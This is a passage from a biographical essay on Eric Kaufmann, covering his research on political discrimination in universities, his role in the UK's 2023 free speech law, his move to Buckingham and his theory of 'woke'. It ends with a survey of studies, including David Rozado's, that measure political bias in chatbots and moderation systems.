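Kaufmann agrees that both sides discriminate at similar rates, but argues that the right suffers more because it is outnumbered 14 to 1 in the social sciences and humanities in his North American surveys. The free speech organisation FIRE defended him on the same grounds in *Canaries in the coal mine*. But the American figures for ordinary hiring hardly support this argument. A faculty that was 70 per cent left, 25 per cent centre and 5 per cent right would have the same 14 to 1 ratio. About 12 per cent of its members would discriminate against a conservative and about 10 per cent against a leftist, because centrists and some leftists are wary of leftists.

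The case is stronger for grants. In the American survey, 24 per cent of academics on the left said they would mark down a conservative's proposal, and Kaufmann found that favouritism towards left-leaning work often cancelled out the bias against it. The case is stronger still for Trump supporters, though an academic might refuse to hire one for reasons that would not apply to other conservatives. A list experiment about a left-wing candidate would help settle how much of the gap is real, but the British experiment covered only Leavers. The American results are also evidence against tripling every figure for admitted discrimination. The list experiment's estimate for Trump supporters was less than twice the admitted share, and among PhD students the two were almost the same, at 35 and 33 per cent.

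Kaufmann's claim that many academics keep quiet has better support. In a later survey, *Is Academic Freedom Under Threat?*, 35 per cent of academics in Britain and 50 per cent in the United States said they felt the need to hide or censor their political beliefs on campus. Kaufmann had also surveyed British graduates in other jobs and found them about as willing to discriminate as academics, but university employees were far more likely to say that a Brexit supporter would be uncomfortable speaking up.

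### Free speech law and think tanks

A few weeks after Simpson and Kaufmann's first report, the Conservative Party promised in its manifesto for the December 2019 election to strengthen academic freedom. Their second report supplied much of the detail, proposing an Academic Freedom Bill and a Director for Academic Freedom at the Office for Students, England's university regulator. The head of Index on Censorship wrote the foreword, and Policy Exchange published praise from Ruth Kelly, a former Labour Education Secretary.

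In February 2021 the government published its plans in a policy paper. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where Simpson works, the paper cites the Policy Exchange report widely and adopts its proposals for a free speech champion and a new registration condition for universities. Times Higher Education's *Birkbeck lecturer resigns over Eric Kaufmann ‘political project’* (2021) called the report the blueprint for the bill that followed, which also aimed to let individuals sue universities and students' unions. The bill became the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, and The European Conservative credits Kaufmann with helping to design it. His influence on the law's content is therefore well documented, but it is harder to say whether ministers would have legislated without him.

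Kaufmann wanted other countries to copy the British approach. He argued in Quillette that leaving dissenters to defend themselves in court concedes defeat, because the legal process is itself a punishment, and he compared intervention in universities to the desegregation of southern universities in the 1960s. Wilson had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying Kaufmann had no evidence that government interference would reduce political discrimination rather than increase it. But Kaufmann opposed some Republican measures, including attacks on tenure and bans on optional courses in critical race theory, which treats racism as built into laws and institutions. The America First Policy Institute later used his figures to raise the question of outside intervention in American universities.

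Kaufmann did most of this work through think tanks, and sources differ on his rank at one of them, the Manhattan Institute. Policy Exchange listed him as a senior fellow in 2019 and 2020. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, calls him an adjunct fellow on its own page, and did so when it reposted his 2023 essay *From Monoculture to Counterculture*. The Centre for Heterodox Social Science, which Kaufmann directs, describes him as a senior fellow at Policy Exchange, the Manhattan Institute and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute in Canada, but the Manhattan Institute is the better authority on its own titles. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute was publishing his work by March 2021, when Kaufmann (2021) argued there that self-censorship was a bigger problem than the few cases that reached the news.

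### Leaving Birkbeck

Kaufmann announced on 2 October 2023 that he was leaving Birkbeck after twenty years. Explaining his decision that month in *From monoculture to counterculture*, published in The Critic, he wrote that he had faced five years of hostility from radical staff and students, which began when he started voicing his opinions more forthrightly around the publication of *Whiteshift*. Student activists organised Twitter campaigns against him, and an open letter called on the university to fire him. Colleagues and students also made formal complaints, which led to internal investigations. He described fearing for his job but reported no penalty. Most colleagues he had known for years stayed civil, and he found the university's leaders "pragmatic and non-ideological".

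Lisa Tilley, a politics lecturer and colleague of Kaufmann's, had already resigned in 2021 and explained why in a blog post, which Times Higher Education reported. She wrote that Kaufmann "openly advocates for white racial self-interest politics", that he denigrated left-wing students and colleagues with phrases such as "woke Taliban", and that his followers on the far right affected staff and students. She also accused him of campaigning to ban or discredit critical race theory, and said that students had asked whether they could legally cite it in their assignments.

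Kaufmann rejected the charge of racism and said he had always been courteous to Tilley. In his 2023 essay he called her an ideologue and disputed her suggestion that he had driven her out of academia, pointing out that she had taken a job at SOAS, a neighbouring college. Tilley was partly right about his position on critical race theory. In Quillette he had opposed banning optional courses but wanted to prohibit teaching that was both compulsory and uncritical. Without taking sides, Birkbeck said publicly that it was committed to equality and diversity and had formal procedures for investigating concerns.

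Kaufmann wrote that Birkbeck's uncertain finances also "played a role" in his decision. They were hurting other departments too, and Leiter Reports' *The Birkbeck catastrophe, the case of the philosophy department* (2023) reported that six of the college's 14 philosophers were retiring or leaving. The financial trouble added to his political worries, because Birkbeck merged his department with others where he had more critics. He feared that activists in the new department would use the ethics committee to block his research. He wrote that this had happened to several colleagues he knew, but he does not say that it had happened to him.

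### The Centre for Heterodox Social Science

Kaufmann chose Buckingham, a private university, partly because it had ranked first for freedom of speech in that year's National Student Survey. In his essay he called it a "balanced free space" rather than a conservative alternative, and guessed that most of its staff and students still leaned left. He planned to open the centre and launch a low-cost online course on the origins and effects of woke ideology in January 2024. According to the university, he now also directs a master's degree in the Politics of Cultural Conflict and a doctoral programme in Cultural Politics.

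The centre uses "heterodox" to mean research that it considers difficult or impossible to pursue in universities that accept only a narrow range of findings. It does not intend to study race and IQ. Its subjects include whether discrimination explains gaps in achievement between races and sexes, why scholars pay less attention to left-wing than to right-wing extremism, and how much people know about slavery and colonialism outside the West. It admits that its explanations may be wrong and says that open argument and falsifiable measurement should decide whether they are.

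The centre also describes itself as a hub for "like-minded researchers", but Kaufmann's own theory is that scholars who share a political outlook stop checking one another's work. That could happen at Buckingham as easily as at Birkbeck. He defends the centre by saying that it offsets a much larger imbalance. He counts about 150 non-leftist research centres in the United States and says that Britain had none. That justifies the centre for academia as a whole, but its own studies will still need outside critics.

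The centre names no funders on the page that sets out its aims. Its people include academics such as Goodwin, a visiting professor, as well as the choreographer Rosie Kay and the psychotherapist and campaigner James Esses. David Rozado, who has a doctorate in computer science, is an honorary research fellow.

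## The theory of woke and the turn to AI, 2022 to 2026

Within a year of leaving Birkbeck, Kaufmann published a general theory of the outlook he blamed for his troubles there. The book came out in 2024 under two titles. Forum Press published the British edition, *Taboo: How Making Race Sacred Produced a Cultural Revolution*, on 4 July, according to UnHerd's *Eric Kaufmann*. Bombardier Books published the American edition, *The Third Awokening: A 12-Point Plan for Rolling Back Progressive Extremism*. In a May 2024 podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Potential Solutions To Fix Mass Indoctrination*, the psychologist Jordan Peterson introduced it as a single new book coming out "in two different forms".

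### Woke and cultural socialism

Kaufmann defines woke as making historically marginalised race, gender and sexual groups sacred. People who hold something sacred refuse to weigh it against other goods and treat a challenge to it as an offence. On this definition, believing that racism is widespread does not necessarily make someone woke, but thinking it shameful to ask how widespread it is probably would.

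He calls the political programme that follows "cultural socialism". Economic socialists want to equalise wealth between classes, while cultural socialists want equal outcomes for identity groups and want to protect them from emotional harm. Kaufmann contrasts this with cultural liberalism, which offers everyone the same opportunities and freedoms. Root's *Reading Eric Kaufmann’s ‘Taboo’ in the Church of England* treats the slide from cultural liberalism to cultural socialism as the central subject of *Taboo*. Kaufmann had given academics a version of this choice in his 2021 survey, in the question about reading lists.

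Kaufmann's history begins in the United States in the 1960s, when open racism came to be seen as disgraceful. He argues that this norm became a taboo with no clear limits. In his account, activists extended the meaning of racism from hatred and exclusion to unequal results and careless words, and campaigners on sex and gender claimed the same protection for their own groups. The book's American title refers to the third of three waves, which came in the late 1960s, around 1990 with the quarrels over "political correctness", and in the 2010s.

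His earlier books started the story decades before the 1960s. The new book shifts the emphasis from the intellectuals who had the ideas to the many more people who felt unable to reject them.

This puts him at odds with many of his allies, including conservative writers such as Christopher Rufo, who trace woke ideas to Marxist theorists, especially Herbert Marcuse. Kaufmann mainly blames "bleeding heart liberals", in the words of The Spectator's *Eric Kaufmann*. According to Hacking State's *Eric Kaufmann*, he thinks a quasi-religious left-liberalism did more than radical theory to spread woke, with help from humanistic psychotherapy, its language of trauma and the motto "be kind". In his account, the emotional core of woke is the feeling that minorities are good and majorities are bad, which people can have without reading Marcuse.

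Some of the evidence fits Kaufmann's account. In a column for The Times, he wrote that woke beliefs were strongest in universities, schools, museums and human resources departments. Universities do not help settle the argument, because they contain both radical theorists and sympathetic liberals. Human resources departments are better evidence for his account, because few personnel managers are likely to have studied critical theory. But they also have to keep their employers out of court, and a firm that fears a discrimination claim may adopt diversity training whatever its managers feel. To show that sympathy caused the change, Kaufmann would need cases in which institutions changed without that legal pressure.

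In *An Anatomy of the British War*, a critical article in *Race & Class*, Davies and MacRae (2023) discuss Kaufmann among academics and commentators who have recently described wokeness as a pseudo-religion. They note that the economist Friedrich Hayek had called social justice a "quasi-religious superstition" in 1973. An old idea may still be right, but the criticism points to a real difficulty, which is that "sacred" can easily become a name for any moral conviction the speaker doesn't share. Kaufmann's best defence against this criticism is an experiment like his 2017 survey on racial self-interest, which varied the race of the woman in the question. A gap between the answers is evidence of a double standard whether or not the religious comparison is right.

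Kaufmann was unsure that the movement would fade on its own. In his Times column he listed the signs that led others to think it had peaked, including cuts to diversity budgets at American technology firms and a fall in media use of phrases such as "white privilege". He thought it could still grow stronger in Britain. Before the 2024 election he wrote in The Spectator that Labour's manifesto gave "a green light" to activists in government, schools, universities and corporations. Some of what he described was more hopeful. His Hacking State interview also covered a shift to the right among Generation Z, which fits poorly with his 2021 forecast that younger academics would make universities less tolerant. The full title of a later interview, Fountain's *Woke's 1960s Origins, the Race Taboo*, includes "the End of the Progressive Era".

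### Using government against institutions

Kaufmann's remedy depends on elected government because conservatives can win elections but have few people in universities, museums and professional bodies, and are unlikely to gain many soon. In Independent Women's *Eric Kaufmann on the Power of Bureaucracy* (2022), he and his host discussed how the right might compress its own "long march" through the institutions into the years before a younger generation takes power. They also discussed whether new protected classes might be the only answer to censorship. If discrimination law covered political beliefs as it covers religion, it would generally stop employers from dismissing people for being conservative.

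His earlier proposals for an academic freedom director and a ban on compulsory, uncritical teaching of critical race theory would also have the state limit what institutions may do to the people in them.

Liberals have usually defended universities, churches and charities against governments that wanted to control their ideas, so an obvious objection to government intervention in universities is that it is illiberal. Kaufmann replies by appealing to negative liberty, which means freedom from interference by others. In his view, a university that punishes a lecturer for an opinion interferes with that lecturer just as a ministry would. If the government stops the university, the lecturer is freer, and the university loses only its power over someone else. He would therefore put the freedom of individuals ahead of the autonomy of institutions.

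That is a good argument for rules against punishing people, but a weaker one for rules about what people may teach, because banning a kind of lesson restricts any teacher who wants to give it. Kaufmann can answer that pupils cannot opt out of a compulsory lesson, which is presumably why he would not restrict optional courses. But someone working for the government of the day would still have to judge whether a lesson is uncritical. Governments also change, and Labour halted the 2023 free speech act within weeks of taking office in July 2024.

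Donald Trump's second term made the problem harder to avoid. Times Higher Education's *Are anti-‘woke’ academics enjoying Donald Trump’s presidency?* described tensions among such academics as his administration attacked research funding and the enrolment of international students. It gave an early example of these tensions at Buckingham, where Kaufmann's centre is based. The university's vice-chancellor, James Tooley, calls himself a classical liberal and "would be happy if the state removed itself altogether from education". Kaufmann, by contrast, wants the state to intervene in universities.

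### UnHerd and David Rozado

Kaufmann also writes for UnHerd, a British opinion website. AllSides' *Eric Kaufmann* calls him "a writer at Unherd", but his UnHerd author page gives only his professorship and his book, so he is best described as a contributor. In *The rise of campus antisemitism should come as no surprise*, for example, he argued that the loss of viewpoint diversity in higher education had played a major role in that rise.

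Kaufmann's documented connection with AI is through institutions rather than his own research. UnHerd was quick to cover the politics of ChatGPT, and the Manhattan Institute, where he is an adjunct fellow, has published reports on political bias in AI. David Rozado, a computer scientist and honorary fellow of Kaufmann's centre, wrote those reports.

Rozado began by giving ChatGPT several online political quizzes within days of its launch in late 2022. Its answers were broadly left-liberal. Rob Lownie reported the experiment in UnHerd (2022) and repeated one of the items, "The freer the market, the freer the people". ChatGPT had answered "Disagree" for Rozado, but it answered "Strongly disagree" for Lownie and gave reasons. Rozado thought the most likely cause of the left-liberal answers was that the model's internet training text contained too much from establishment sources, which could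 have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending the result.

He extended the work in 2023 in the Manhattan Institute's *Danger in the Machine*, which used 15 political tests on the version of ChatGPT released that January. All but one placed it on the left. He also examined OpenAI's moderation system, a separate program that labels text as hateful or acceptable. It was more likely to flag the same negative comment if it was about women rather than men, or about liberals rather than conservatives.

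The moderation result is more directly relevant to Kaufmann's idea of sacred groups than the quizzes are. A model's answers can favour higher taxes without implying that any group is sacred, whereas changing only the group in a sentence tests for a double standard, much as Kaufmann's survey did. But the result does not necessarily mean the moderation system treats women as sacred. If its training examples contained more real abuse of women than of men, it could have learned to treat hostile sentences about women as riskier.

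Political quizzes drew a more basic criticism in 2023, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined another group's paper claiming that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats on most questions. They put the paper's 62 questions to the chatbot themselves, and reported in Normal Tech's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 84 per cent of them. Willison, in a piece with the same title, pointed out that the paper had tested an older model rather than ChatGPT, and had made it choose from four options between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Few people use a chatbot that way, so a model forced to choose may reveal a lean that its users would hardly ever see.

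Rozado accepted much of this. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report the Manhattan Institute published that January, wrote that quizzes have biases of their own and that their fixed answers do not reflect ordinary use. He kept them as one of four methods:

- He compared the wording of AI-generated text with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. If one party says "estate tax" and the other "death tax", a model's choice of phrase counts towards one side.
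- He asked models for policy recommendations and classified the political viewpoints in them.
- He measured how positive or negative the models were when they wrote about public figures from each party.
- He gave the models standard political orientation tests.

Most of the systems leaned left on the combined measures, some much more than others. The agreement between the measures matters because they have different weaknesses. A model trained on a lot of academic prose might sound like a Democrat without recommending Democratic policies, and a model might write coldly about a politician because of a scandal rather than the politician's party. Neither problem would explain the policy recommendations. Rozado also stressed that the lean is not built into the technology, since developers can move a model left or right by training it further on politically slanted text. He recommended that AI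 systems put factual accuracy first, stay neutral on most lawful questions of value, and be independently monitored.

Rozado's results also hold outside American politics. In *The Politics of AI* (Rozado, 2024), written for the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, he tested 24 models on British and European issues. All but one, a model built to be right of centre, leaned left in almost every category.

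### Evidence from other researchers

Rozado's reports come from think tanks on the right, so it matters whether others find the same thing. The best early check came from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, who asked Americans to judge the models' answers to political questions. Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reported that people saw a Democratic slant in the answers of one of these models, o3, on 27 topics and no slant on three. Its average score was -0.17, a mild lean. Many models became more neutral when the researchers told them to, and users trusted those answers more.

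In June 2026 the Washington Post adapted the same team's questions to test chatbots. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul 2026) found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning arguments in just one. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. Even Grok, which Elon Musk's company markets as an alternative to liberal chatbots, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. The lean therefore persisted in 2026, but Gemini's results show that a company can largely avoid one-sided answers.

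OpenAI's own evaluation, from October 2025, gives a very different impression. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some angrily partisan, and had a model grade the answers for five faults, such as expressing personal political opinions or covering only one side. It reported that its GPT-5 models were about 30 per cent less biased than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. The last figure is a poor guide to bias in political conversations, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* noted that Anthropic had released a similar study of its own models within weeks, and described both as "purporting to show" that the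 models were not ideologically biased.

The Post and OpenAI were also measuring different things. An answer can be calm, factual and free of personal opinion and still give only one side's arguments. However, a one-sided answer is not always a fault. Neuman and colleagues distinguish political bias from legitimate differences over what the evidence supports, and a model that gave equal space to both sides of a settled factual question would be less accurate. One-sidedness is harder to judge on questions of value, such as how many immigrants a country should admit, which evidence cannot settle.

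Results also depend on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues in Swedish politics. The researchers gave the models realistic tasks, such as writing opinion pieces and social media posts, and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no party and were usually near the middle. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. In Denmark, University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reported that popular chatbots were centrist or left of centre, and that all of them tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote. A model in the middle of Swedish politics could count as left-wing in the United States, where both parties accept a smaller welfare state.

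Nearly all these tests question a model that has no information about the person asking. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points out that ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations in its answers. The Princeton researchers therefore audited ChatGPT on the 2026 midterm elections through the accounts of 160 real users, with the memory feature both on and off.

Researchers agree less on why models lean left. Neuman and colleagues consider several explanations, including Rozado's first one, the training text. They also found that the liberal lean generally increases in the later stages of training, when developers reward answers that human raters prefer and discourage harmful ones. That could reflect the raters' politics, the company's rules about harm, or both. A Ghent University study, which compared how 19 models described political figures, places more emphasis on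 the makers' influence. Its co-author Tijl De Bie, quoted in PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, argues that people from different cultures will disagree about what "neutral" means.

Political pressure has had little visible effect on chatbots so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven of them with political quizzes and found that only Grok's political position had shifted significantly as power changed hands in Washington. In July 2025 Trump issued an executive order that calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and some Democrats fear it will tilt AI to the right. Their worry resembles the liberal objection to Kaufmann's plans for universities, because in both cases a government would decide what counts as neutral.
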